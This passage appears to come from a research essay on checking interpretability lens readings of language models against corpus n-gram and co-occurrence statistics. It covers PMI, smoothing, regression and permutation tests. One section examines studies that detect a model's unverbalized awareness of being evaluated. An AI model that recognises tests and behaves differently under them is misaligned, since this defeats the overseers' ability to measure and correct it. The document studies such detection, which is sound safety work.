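Liu and colleagues measured how long the matches usually are by searching the Pile's training set for text from its validation set. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the validation text, because the ∞-gram could otherwise copy its answers from the same document. The median effective n was 7 and the mean was 9.1, so a 5-gram table usually discards context that the corpus could have matched. The ∞-gram gave the true next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for shorter n-grams. When the effective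 n was 16 or more, it did so in over 75% of cases.

An estimate is sparse when a single token has all the probability, as with "Approach". More than half of the estimates in this test were sparse, and their single continuation was correct 75% of the time. That accuracy is impressive for next-token prediction, but a one-token baseline is awkward for checking a lens. If the lens lists ten tokens, at least nine will seem unexplained by the corpus, though most of them may be common continuations of a slightly shorter context.

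A sparse estimate also looks the same whether it comes from 42 occurrences or from one. Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that contexts of about 20 tokens or more rarely occur twice in the Pile, and those that do are mostly parts of longer duplicated passages. In a random sample of contexts from Pythia's 2,048-token training sequences, at most about 1% would be short enough to avoid this problem.

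Infini-gram returns the matched ending and its count along with the ∞-gram distribution, so a researcher can see how much text the distribution is based on. If the count is small, I expect a shorter ending that occurs at least a hundred times or so to give a more useful list of predicted tokens.

 The threshold is arbitrary, so it belongs among the choices to settle in advance.

The ∞-gram has mixed results with facts. Liu and colleagues found it good at finishing long words, common phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at producing the first token of a name, which often contains the factual content. They also mention evidence that it can greatly outperform Llama 2 70B on factual recall tests such as LAMA. LAMA asks for facts in short fill-in-the-blank sentences, which may be closer to the corpus's wording.

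There is a theoretical reason to treat ratios of counts as what the corpus "predicts". For a given full context $x$, the training loss is

$$-\sum_v \text{cnt}(xv)\,\log p(v \mid x)$$

and the probabilities that minimise it are $\text{cnt}(xv)/\text{cnt}(x)$. A model with unlimited capacity, trained to the minimum, would reproduce these ratios exactly. Izzo calls them the empirical next-token distribution and studies only contexts that occur in the training text, because a backed-off estimate has no such direct connection to the loss. A researcher who writes a new prompt has no choice but to back off. A lens reading may then differ from the ∞-gram simply because the model used the earlier words that the ∞-gram dropped.

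Strictly, the loss covers only contexts that begin at the start of a training sequence, which would rule out most of the matches in an index. But Izzo found that the Pythia models' predictions were closer to the ordinary counts than to counts restricted to the starts of sequences, partly because the restricted counts are based on about 1/2,000 as much data. Ordinary counts from an index are therefore good enough.

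### Words that occur near the prompt words

To score looser associations, like the one between "Jordan" and "basketball", divide the corpus into $W$ windows of equal length. Let $n_v$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of windows that contain $v$ and $c$, and let $n_{vc}$ be the number that contain both. The conditional co-occurrence probability is

$$P(v \mid c) = \frac{n_{vc}}{n_c}$$

This is the chance that a window containing $c$ also contains $v$, in any order. It picks up topics as well as phrases, but very common words score highly next to anything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by dividing by the word's overall frequency:

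$$\text{PMI}(v, c) = \log_2 \frac{P(v \mid c)}{P(v)} = \log_2 \frac{n_{vc}\,W}{n_v\,n_c}$$

Here $P(v)$ is $n_v/W$, the share of all windows that contain $v$. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would if independent, and each additional bit doubles that rate.

The following counts are invented. A corpus has $W = 1{,}000{,}000$ windows, and $n_c = 2{,}000$ of them contain "coffee". The expected column shows $n_v n_c / W$, the number of windows that would contain both "coffee" and word $v$ if the two occurred independently, where $n_v$ is the number of windows containing $v$.

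| Token | Windows with the token | Windows with "coffee" too | Expected | P(v given "coffee") | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| cup | 10,000 | 600 | 20 | 0.30 | 4.91 |
| beans | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.10 | 6.64 |
| engine | 5,000 | 8 | 10 | 0.004 | −0.32 |
| insomnia | 200 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 2.32 |

Ranked by conditional probability, the tokens are "the", "cup", "beans", "engine", "insomnia". "Engine" ranks above "insomnia" even though it occurs near "coffee" slightly less often than it would by chance. Ranked by PMI, the order is "beans", "cup", "insomnia", "the", "engine". "Beans" comes first because it occurs near "coffee" a hundred times as often as it would by chance, while the PMI of "the" is almost zero.

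Whether to rank tokens by conditional probability or by pointwise mutual information (PMI) depends on the lens. A lens that favours common tokens will match the conditional-probability ranking more closely, so comparing it with the PMI ranking could make it look more independent of the corpus than it is.

### Why PMI overrates rare words

PMI puts "insomnia" well above "the", but the evidence behind it is only two windows. If "insomnia" and "coffee" were unrelated, the number of joint windows would roughly follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4. The probability of two or more would be

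$$1 - e^{-0.4}(1 + 0.4) \approx 0.06$$

This is weak evidence of an association for a single word chosen in advance, and weaker still for a search through a whole vocabulary. Among 10,000 unrelated words as rare as "insomnia", about 600 would have at least two joint windows by chance, each with a PMI of 2.32 or more. Even 0.06 may be too low, because the calculation treats windows as independent, while two windows from the same article, or from two copies of it, should count as one piece of evidence.

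The association with "the", by contrast, is tiny but almost certainly real under the same assumption, because its 1,900 joint windows are more than seven standard deviations above the expected 1,800. PMI doesn't reflect the amount of evidence because it measures only the strength of an association.

The problem is worst for the rarest tokens. Suppose a misspelling occurs in one window of the corpus, and that window happens to contain "coffee". Its PMI with "coffee" is $\log_2 500$, or 8.97, the highest value any token can have. An unsmoothed PMI list from a real corpus therefore tends to start with typos, usernames and fragments.

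The simplest remedy is to leave out tokens with fewer than about five or ten joint windows. Another is to add a constant to the counts. Adding 1 to both the observed and expected number of joint windows lowers the misspelling's score from 8.97 to 1.00 and that of "insomnia" from 2.32 to 1.10, while "beans" falls only to 6.07 and "cup" to 4.84.

Researchers who build word vectors often raise word counts to the power 0.75 before turning them into probabilities, which makes rare words look more common and lowers their PMI. In the example, this would move the misspelling just below "beans" but leave it above "cup", so a minimum count is still useful. Researchers also often replace negative PMI values with zero, because these values can arise by chance. For "engine", with 10 joint windows expected, a count of 8 or fewer would occur by chance about a third of the time.

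PMI needs an adjustment when the counts come from infini-gram, which looks for terms within a set distance of each other instead of dividing the corpus into windows. With the default distance of 100 tokens, each occurrence of "coffee" has about 200 positions around it where the other word could be. If infini-gram's AND count replaces $n_{vc}$ and the number of tokens replaces $W$, two unrelated words will therefore have a PMI of about $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, instead of 0. The ranking of moderately rare words is unaffected, but a positive score is a sign of association only after the researcher subtracts those 7.6 bits.

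### Prompts with several relevant words

Most prompts contain more than one word that matters. The most direct approach is to count windows that contain all of these words and the candidate, but the counts soon fall to zero. In addition, infini-gram's distance limit for AND queries applies between neighbouring terms, so three terms can be spread over about 200 tokens at the default setting.

Jia and colleagues combined pairwise counts instead, using naive Bayes, which assumes that the context words are independent of each other once the candidate is known. In their study the candidates were diagnoses and the context words were symptoms. Apart from smoothing, their method ranks candidates in the same order as

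$$\text{score}(v) = \log_2 P(v) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{PMI}(v, c_i)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the context words. With one context word, this is just the logarithm of $P(v \mid c)$. Each additional word adds its own PMI.

The independence assumption fails badly for words that often appear together. Suppose "basketball" has a PMI of 7 bits with "Michael" and 7 bits with "Jordan", mostly because of the same passages about Michael Jordan. Naive Bayes adds them to get 14 bits, which turns a 128-fold association into a 16,384-fold one. Treating "Michael Jordan" as a single phrase avoids this double counting.

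Smoothing also matters more in a sum. Jia and colleagues added 0.001 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a constant this small, changing a joint count from 0 to 1 affects the score as much as changing it from 1 to 1,000, so one missing pair can outweigh several strong associations. Infini-gram's sampling sometimes returns a zero for words that do occur together. A larger constant is safer if any of the counts are estimates.

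### Choices to make before looking at the lens

The formulas leave several decisions to the researcher, most obviously the window size. Narrow windows favour words from the same phrase or sentence, and wide ones favour words from the same topic. A window of about 100 tokens suits the J-lens for the reasons given earlier, but 20 or 50 would also be defensible.

Because the J-lens covers only effects on the current and later positions, "basketball" should arguably be counted only when it comes after "Jordan". infini-gram's AND queries can't specify word order, so the researcher would have to retrieve a sample of the matching passages and check which word comes first.

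The context should include only words that the model has already read. The word "sport", for example, comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, so it cannot have influenced the hidden state at "Jordan". Function words such as "of" add little, so they are usually best left out. Whether to include words from instructions is harder to judge, but in the citrus experiment described earlier, leaving out "citrus fruits" would make "orange" look far more surprising than it is.

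Three window sizes, two directions and four plausible sets of context words already give 24 baselines for one reading. Someone who hopes the lens has found hidden reasoning could easily choose a baseline that gives the interesting token a low score, and a sceptic one that gives it a high score. Both could do so in good faith, because each choice can seem sensible after they have seen the lens list.

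Jia and colleagues' results show roughly how much such choices can matter. They decided in advance to use five symptoms per question and had GPT-4o extract them with a prompt that did not mention diagnosis, so that it would not favour symptoms pointing to an answer. When they let GPT-4o choose the number of symptoms, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with RedPajama counts and by 1.6 with Dolma counts. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, still with five symptoms, lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with Dolma counts. These are averages, and the ranking for a single prompt could change much more.

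Jurafsky and Martin warn about the same problem in evaluating language models, where testing many versions on the same data gradually tunes the model to that data. Their solution, a separate development set for trying things out, also works here. A researcher can compare windows, smoothing constants and rules for picking context words on one set of prompts, write down the chosen settings, and only then run the lens on the prompts that will appear in the results. If two settings still seem equally good, reporting both baselines is better than choosing between them after seeing the lens list.

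## Comparing a lens reading with the corpus prediction

Suppose a model reads "Ana finished her fifth coffee" and a researcher applies a lens at the word "coffee". In a middle layer, the 50 highest-scoring tokens include "beans", "cup" and "insomnia". The first two score highly in the coffee table of the previous section, so the corpus predicts them. "Insomnia" is more interesting, since it might mean that the model has already worked out what five coffees will do to Ana. It might also be there just because the word sometimes turns up near "coffee". (The lens results in this example are as fictional as the counts.)

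To compare a lens reading with the corpus prediction, the researcher first fixes the layers, the token positions and k, the number of top-ranked tokens to list. The researcher then runs the lens and records the score and rank of every token in the vocabulary, because later steps need scores for tokens outside the top k. Next, the researcher scores the same tokens with the baselines, measures how well the two sets of scores agree, and tests whatever the baselines leave unexplained.

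*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has a good way of choosing layers that does not depend on its own results. It uses the range in which Gurnee and colleagues had found the J-lens most informative, 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which corresponds to layers 24 to 58 of its own model. It then averages each score over all 35 layers, which leaves one score per position.

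Lens readings also depend on the text used to compute the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) computed several J-lenses for Ministral-3-8B from different samples of 100 texts, then applied them to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. Two lenses from samples in the same language gave different top tokens on 1% to 10% of prompts, depending on the layer. An English and a Chinese lens gave different top tokens on 64% to 100%. A corpus baseline is unlikely to match a lens better than a copy of that lens recomputed from a different sample does. The text used to compute the J-lens matrix should also be in the same language as the text used for the counts.

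### Overlap and rank correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is top-k overlap, the share of the lens's top k tokens ($L_k$) that are also in the baseline's top k ($B_k$):

$$O_k = \frac{|L_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

With k = 50, "beans" and "cup" would probably be in both lists. "Insomnia" would be in the lens list only, because hundreds of unrelated rare words happen to have a PMI with "coffee" that is at least as high.

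Overlap ignores the order within each list and treats a token in 51st place like one in last place. The count is also hard to interpret. Two random lists of 50 from a vocabulary of 50,000 share 0.05 tokens on average, so almost any overlap beats chance. A more useful baseline is the lens list's overlap with the corpus list for a different prompt. If the lens list for "coffee" shares 12 tokens with the corpus list for "coffee" and 11 with the corpus list for "tractor", most of the agreement comes from tokens that rank high whatever the prompt.

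Gurnee and colleagues used a reference of this kind in an appendix to their paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal. They asked a model to think about a concept and do a sum while copying a sentence. At positions where the J-lens top ten included words for one task, it also included words for the other 9% of the time. That figure is informative only in comparison with the 29% they found when they took the other task's words from a separate prompt.

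It takes less work to measure only how common the listed tokens are. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) does this for lists that come from a model's weights, using the corpus frequency ranks of the 16 highest-scoring and 16 lowest-scoring tokens. This can show that a list leans towards common words, but not whether those words tend to appear near "coffee".

Spearman rank correlation uses the whole order. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For $n$ tokens without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks,

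$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the lens orders the five words in the coffee table as "beans", "cup", "insomnia", "the", "engine". PMI gives the same order, so ρ is 1. Conditional probability gives "the", "cup", "beans", "engine", "insomnia". The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ is 0.1. The same reading can therefore match the corpus perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the baseline. Even a ρ of 1 doesn't explain "insomnia", because ranks ignore distances. The word comes third in both orders, but it could be just behind "cup" in the lens and far behind it in PMI.

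Over a full vocabulary, the result depends mostly on tens of thousands of tokens that nobody would look at, many of them with unreliable counts. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), which studies how models represent plain token frequency, keeps only the most frequent 70% of the vocabulary for this reason. Restricting the calculation to tokens in either top-k list makes two unrelated orderings appear strongly opposed, because a token in only one list ranks high on one side and low on the other. Choosing the tokens by frequency alone is safer.

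Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) already use Spearman correlation to compare models with the ∞-gram in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Their measure, distributional memorization, comes from earlier work. For each answer in a question-answering test, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, once with the model's probabilities and once with the ∞-gram's. The measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of products. It shows whether the model and the corpus-based ∞-gram give higher probability to the same answers, not whether they rank the vocabulary similarly after one prompt. It also uses the model's final output rather than a lens reading.

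Li and colleagues report how much of each prompt the ∞-gram matched, and a lens study should do the same. On their trivia questions, 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, and only 1.3% were longer than eight. A high correlation on those questions therefore mostly reflects agreement about short phrases. The ∞-gram is also awkward for ranking a vocabulary, because most tokens get a probability of zero and so tie.

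### KL divergence

KL divergence, which also serves as the training objective of the tuned lens, compares probabilities instead of ranks:

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{lens}}\,\|\,P_{\text{corpus}}) = \sum_v P_{\text{lens}}(v)\,\log_2\frac{P_{\text{lens}}(v)}{P_{\text{corpus}}(v)}$$

This measure is zero if the two distributions are identical. Because it is a sum over tokens, the researcher can list the largest terms to see which tokens contribute most to the disagreement.

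KL divergence is sensitive to tokens that never appear in that context in the corpus. Suppose the lens gives "insomnia" a probability of 2%. If its corpus probability is 0.1%, it adds 0.02 × log₂ 20, or 0.09 bits, to the divergence. If its corpus count is zero and smoothing gives it a probability of one in a million, it adds 0.29 bits. Without smoothing, the divergence is infinite. It is also infinite for nearly any lens reading compared with a sparse ∞-gram estimate, which puts all the probability on one token. KL divergence therefore needs a smoothed baseline, and the smoothing constant can affect the result as much as the lens does.

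KL divergence also requires both sides to be probability distributions over the same outcomes. Co-occurrence scores aren't, because one window contains many words. The five conditional probabilities in the coffee table already add up to 1.355. Dividing them by their total would make the formula work, but the result wouldn't be a prediction of any particular token. I'd therefore use KL divergence only to compare the logit lens or tuned lens with continuation counts, and use ranks or regression for the J-lens.

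### Regression and the residual

A match between lens and corpus can have several causes. "Cup" might score highly because it is a common word, because it often follows "coffee", or because it often occurs nearby. Regression estimates all three effects together:

$$s(v) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P(v) + \beta_2 \log P_n(v \mid \text{context}) + \beta_3\,\text{PMI}(v,c) + \varepsilon(v)$$

Here $s(v)$ is the token's lens score before softmax. The quantity of interest is the residual $\varepsilon(v)$, the part of the score that frequency, n-gram probability and PMI together don't predict. The researcher estimates the coefficients on a separate set of prompts, so that the word under test doesn't influence its own prediction.

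To keep the coffee example simple, suppose only PMI matters, and that on other prompts the best prediction of the lens score was 2 plus the smoothed PMI:

| Token | Smoothed PMI | Predicted lens score | Actual lens score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beans | 6.07 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| cup | 4.84 | 6.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| insomnia | 1.10 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| the | 0.08 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| engine | −0.29 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

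The lens order is still the PMI order, and ρ is still 1, but the residuals separate "insomnia" from the rest.

The individual coefficients are less reliable than the residual. With Stupid Backoff, a candidate that never follows "coffee" gets its n-gram score from its overall frequency, so the first two predictors carry the same information for most of the vocabulary. Weight can then shift from one coefficient to the other with little effect on the predictions, which is why a small $\beta_1$ doesn't show that frequency is unimportant.

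Errors in the counts are a worse problem because they affect the residual. A noisy PMI makes $\beta_3$ too small, so the regression predicts too low a score for words strongly associated with the context. Part of an ordinary association then ends up in the residual, where it looks like something the corpus can't explain. The relationship can also be nonlinear. If lens scores rise steeply at high PMI, a straight-line fit will give every strongly associated word a positive residual.

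Michaelov and colleagues compared models' final predictions with n-gram scores and with the similarity of word vectors. A lens study could add word-vector similarity as another predictor. This would help show whether a difference between the lens reading and the corpus prediction merely reflects closeness in meaning, which sparse co-occurrence counts might miss.

### Matched control tokens

Whether a residual of 3.1 is large for "insomnia" depends on how large the residuals usually are for words like it. The residuals for "cup" and "the" are much smaller, but these words are much more common and have far more reliable counts.

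The researcher therefore collects control tokens that have nothing to do with sleep and occur in about 200 windows, two of which also contain "coffee". The controls should also have the same form as the word under test, for example lower case with a space in front. There should be enough of them, because among 10,000 unrelated words as rare as "insomnia", about 540 would share exactly two windows with "coffee" by chance.

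Suppose the researcher picks 200 controls at random and three of them have a lens score at least as high as that of "insomnia". The permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} = \frac{3+1}{200+1} \approx 0.02$$

where $m$ is the number of controls and $b$ is the number that score at least as high. If corpus statistics were all that mattered, "insomnia" would be equally likely to hold any of the 201 places in the order, and it would come fourth or better about 2% of the time. Since the controls have almost the same predicted score as "insomnia", it makes little difference whether one compares lens scores or residuals.

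The formula includes the added ones because "insomnia" is itself one of the 201 tokens. Without them, a word that beat every control would get a p-value of zero, even though it could have come first by chance. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake in many genetics papers and software packages. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the corrected formula in interpretability research, with 100 random shuffles of the labels and 100 random directions. With 100 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

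*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. For matched controls, the important one is that the word under test is interchangeable with its controls apart from the effect in question. Matching makes this assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. For example, if most words that share two windows with "coffee" are surnames and brand names, the lens may score them lower than an ordinary noun whatever the prompt.

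Matching on tiny counts is also unreliable because the controls share two windows with "coffee" mostly by chance, while "insomnia" probably has a real association with it. A corpus a hundred times larger might show 200 joint windows for "insomnia" and about 40 for a typical control. The model learned from the larger amount of text, so the test would have compared a moderately associated word with unrelated ones. I would not trust a match based on fewer than about 20 joint windows.

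### A control list from evaluation-awareness research

Some J-lens studies already use control words, though not matched ones. To score how strongly Claude recognises that it is in a test, Gurnee and colleagues took the average lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 common concrete nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* recreates this score for Qwen3.5-27B and lists all 100 nouns, which include "coffee" and "mug".

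The nouns are not matched for frequency. Neither account of the score describes such matching, and the list mixes everyday words like "window" and "kitchen" with much rarer ones like "quilt" and "kayak". The nouns aren't matched for co-occurrence either, since few of them relate to research, software or fiction.

The subtraction removes anything that shifts the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. The researchers also used the score to compare prompts. If "simulation" always scores a bit higher than "kayak" because it is more common, that difference is the same for every prompt and doesn't affect an AUC. Frequency would matter only if some prompts raised the lens scores of common words more than others did.

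Co-occurrence is the bigger weakness, because "simulation" should score higher than "kayak" in any discussion of software or research, whether or not the model suspects a test. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "fictional" might appear when someone is just discussing fiction, and suggest using a language model to filter out such cases. In transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, their score separated positions that another interpretability method had flagged as test-aware from unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.853. A version of the score with 100 nouns that occur as often as "simulation" near the words in those transcripts would show how much of that separation comes from subject matter.

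### The same token in another context

The researcher can compare the score for "insomnia" across two prompts instead of comparing it with the scores for other words. The second prompt could be "Ana spilled her fifth coffee", since the word's overall frequency and its association with "coffee" stay the same. If the score is much lower after "spilled", "coffee" alone cannot explain the original reading. The researcher still has to check how often "insomnia" occurs near "finished" and "spilled", and report the change in the residual.

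A single pair of prompts is weak evidence. With ten pairs, the researcher can randomly swap the "finished" and "spilled" labels within each pair and see how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. The labels can be assigned in 1,024 ways, so if all ten differences are in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is about 0.001.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their evaluation-awareness score on pairs of this kind by rewriting prompts from 11 sets of tests to read like real usage while keeping the task the same. The average score fell on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The drop is better evidence than a high score on the original prompts. But the edits removed words that made the prompts look artificial, and those words may well occur near "fictional" and "simulation" in ordinary text, so a corpus baseline would probably fall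 too, though nobody has measured by how much.

In one benchmark in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a trivial difference in context predicted whether the model would emit its marker. Every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone gave an AUC of 0.973. At the first token, the J-lens readout with the extended word list reached 0.975, while the readout modelled on Anthropic's scored 0.022, which is almost perfect prediction in the wrong direction. Counting how often each list's words occur near "Answer" and near "Make" in the pretraining corpus would be a simple check on both readout scores.

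You can also keep the prompt and change the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version ten messages in which a user unwittingly describes something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, words like "danger" and "toxic" were at or near the top of the J-lens list, but in the base model they typically weren't. The pretraining counts are the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference, although the post-training text might.

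### Testing many tokens and layers

The p-value of 0.02 for "insomnia" is valid if the researcher chose the word and the layer before looking at the lens readings, but it would mean almost nothing if the word came from a top-ten list. At most nine tokens can score higher than a token in the top ten. With 200 controls and no ties, the p-value for any word on the list is therefore at most (9+1)/(200+1), which is just under 0.05, so every such word would pass the usual test of significance.

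Searching through layers weakens the result too. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests:

| What the researcher tested | Number of tests | Corrected p-value for "insomnia" |
|---|---|---|
| "insomnia" at one layer | 1 | 0.02 |
| three words at one layer | 3 | 0.06 |
| "insomnia" at 25 layers | 25 | 0.50 |
| three words at 25 layers | 75 | 1 |

Holm's method is less strict about the other results but adjusts the smallest p-value by the same amount. With 25 tests, even a result that beats all 200 controls would fail, because its p-value of 0.005 is multiplied by 25 to give 0.12. The researcher would need at least 500 controls for any result to get below 0.05. Testing all 25,000 entries of a full J-lens reading would require at least 500,000 controls, about ten times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

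Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value also matters most here. Phipson and Smyth describe a study with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each. Without the added ones, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and a multiple-testing correction would leave those zeros unchanged.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because neighbouring layers often give similar readings. It is better to run the same search on every control. The researcher takes the highest score for "insomnia" across the 25 layers, does the same for each control, and compares these maxima. If 14 controls now score at least as high, the p-value is 15/201, or 0.07, and needs no further correction for the layers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies the same principle by swapping the labels within matched pairs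 in each of 99 random trials and repeating the selection with the same rules and thresholds. It then uses Holm's method across targets.

Giving the controls the same search can change a conclusion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also tested ten linear probes, which look for a particular direction in the hidden state. At the position where the probes worked best overall, the best one had a median AUC of 0.661. The researchers applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of their scores at that position was 0.692. A percentile based on 12 directions is rough, but it makes 0.661 less impressive than it first appears. The J-lens's 0.717 was also the best of 22 readouts, at the best of 11 positions.

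If a word attracted attention only because it was in the list, the cleanest test is to keep the word and layer chosen from the old prompts and check them on a new set.

### Published tests

No published study seems to have scored lens lists directly against co-occurrence counts from infini-gram or WIMBD. The full procedure combines parts that researchers have tested only separately, mostly on final outputs or on other kinds of readout. Nobody knows how often it would wrongly flag an ordinary association as something more.

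The closest study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), tested models on prompts that require two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without using the year 1984 if the actress and the country often appeared together in its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore removed every query whose subject and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also left out cases where a model still answered correctly after they replaced the name with "the person".

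In an earlier dataset of questions that require combining two facts, 85% of the subject-answer pairs appeared together in Dolma v1.5 at least once. On queries filtered by co-occurrence counts, models were about a third as likely to combine two facts they knew as they were on comparable unfiltered queries.

Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to see whether Mistral 7B represented the unstated middle step. It appeared more often when that step was a country than when it was a year, and models also answer the country questions far more often. The filter doesn't test this reading, because it removes pairs like Johansson and the United States, while the readout is checked for 1984, which must occur near her name in the training text for the model to learn her birth year. The difference may arise simply because people and universities are mentioned near their countries more often than near the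 relevant years. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear more often in pretraining data. Counting how often each subject occurs with its middle step, and comparing those counts with the Patchscopes results, would be a small addition to their experiment and the first direct test of this kind.

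## How well n-gram counts predict the model's final output

Researchers know much more about how corpus counts compare with a model's final predictions than with its lens readings. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction, so the agreement between counts and output there is the standard for judging agreement at earlier layers.

The rate at which a model's final output matches the corpus's most common continuation is a reference value for judging its earlier layers. Suppose the top token of a logit-lens reading halfway through the model matches that continuation at 40% of positions. If the output matches at 70%, the middle layer's extra mismatches need an explanation. They don't if the output matches at only 43%, because the middle layer then matches the counts almost as often as the output does. The reference value isn't a maximum, since an earlier layer may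 be closer to the counts than the output is, particularly to plain word frequency.

### Predicting text and predicting a model

On held-out Pile text, Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 47% for the ∞-gram and 29% for a 5-gram model. These figures measure agreement with text that people wrote, not with a language model's output, so they don't show how well n-gram counts predict that output.

These figures are also averages over a sample that Liu and colleagues balanced across the Pile's sources. They took 50 documents from each source and cut each one to 1,024 tokens, so small sources count about as much as large ones.

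Two predictors can both be fairly accurate and still often disagree. If a model's top token is right 60% of the time and the corpus's top token is right 47% of the time, the two could agree on anything from 7% to 87% of tokens, depending on whether they are right on the same tokens and make the same mistakes.

The ∞-gram and Llama 2 70B succeed on only some of the same tokens. The ∞-gram was right more often on tokens to which Llama 2 gave a high probability. But where Llama 2 gave the true token almost no probability, the ∞-gram was still right more than 20% of the time, and about 50% of the time when it had only one possible continuation. In the cases where it was right, the counts and the model predicted different tokens. Some of this disagreement may arise because the counts come from the Pile, a substitute for Llama 2's training text, which Meta hasn't released.

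In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave several models the first 50 tokens of a document and let them write the rest. When a model always picks its top token, its text consists of its top predictions, so comparing the n-gram predictions with the text also compares them with the model's predictions. Agreement increased with model size, and the matching passages became slightly longer. They conclude that larger models memorise more of their training text and are more likely to copy it. However, the models wrote most of the context as well as the next token, and their text had longer matches in the corpus than human text does, so agreement could easily be lower on a researcher's own prompts.

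### N-gram rules that match a transformer

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared n-gram counts directly with the predictions of two models, both small by 2024 standards. One had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

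Each of his n-gram rules turns the last few tokens of the context into a search pattern. The rule can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. If the resulting pattern is $\alpha$, the rule gives the next token $t$ the probability

$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{cnt}(\alpha t)}{\text{cnt}(\alpha\,*)}$$

where $*$ stands for any single token. For the context "the tired dog", three of the possible rules are:

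| What the rule does | What it looks up in the training text |
|---|---|
| keeps all three tokens | what follows "the tired dog" |
| drops "tired" | what follows "the dog" |
| replaces "tired" with a wildcard | what follows "the", any one token, then "dog" |

The wildcard rule pools "the tired dog" with "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". This is a crude way to account for cases where the next word doesn't depend much on the adjective.

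There are 233 distinct rules that use up to six tokens of context. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token. On TinyStories he measured closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

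| Rule | Same top token, TinyStories (up to 7 tokens of context) | Same top token, Wikipedia (up to 6 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| longest ending found in the training text | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| closest rule that uses an ending of the context | 65.5% | 51.9% |
| closest rule that keeps or drops any token | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| closest rule, with wildcards too | 77.9% | 64.5% |

One story about a rhinoceros called Roxy includes the text "Roxy loved to climb". The model predicted "play" instead of "climb", and so did the closest rule, which looked up a full stop, any one token and then "loved to".

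Some of the matches counted in the 77.9% are luck, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of rules available, one will sometimes match the model's top token by chance. He points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would score 100%. The extra rules still seem to capture something real, since the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.381 with endings alone to 0.273 with the full set. But he calls the result a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation, because the method can't be used to predict which rule will fit.

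The first row of the table, the ∞-gram with a limit on its length, is the better reference value because finding the longest match requires no knowledge of the model's output. Using only the previous token gave 30% agreement on TinyStories and 26% on Wikipedia, more than half of what the longest match achieved. On Wikipedia, agreement peaked at 43.3% with four tokens of context and then fell slightly. Longer matches are rarer, and a handful of continuations may not reliably indicate what a model predicts. This fits the earlier advice to shorten a match until it has a reasonable count.

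Even when a context is common in the training text, an n-gram rule may not fit the model's predictions well. Nguyen trained the TinyStories model five times on the same stories in different orders and compared the runs on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the five runs agreed, some n-gram rule usually came close to their predictions. The context's count in the training text predicted a close fit much less reliably.

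### The 98% figure

Michaelov and colleagues report seemingly far better agreement. They could explain up to 98% of the variance in models' predictions with three simple quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability with Stupid Backoff, and the similarity between its word vector and the average vector of the words in its context.

They took about 117,000 words in sentences from the web, after checking that the sentences were not in any of the models' training data. For each of 1,418 model checkpoints, they recorded the log-probability the model gave each actual word, then used linear regression to predict these log-probabilities from the three quantities. R², the share of variance explained, is 1 if the regression predicts every value exactly. They held out about a third of the words from the fitting, and R² was almost the same on those words.

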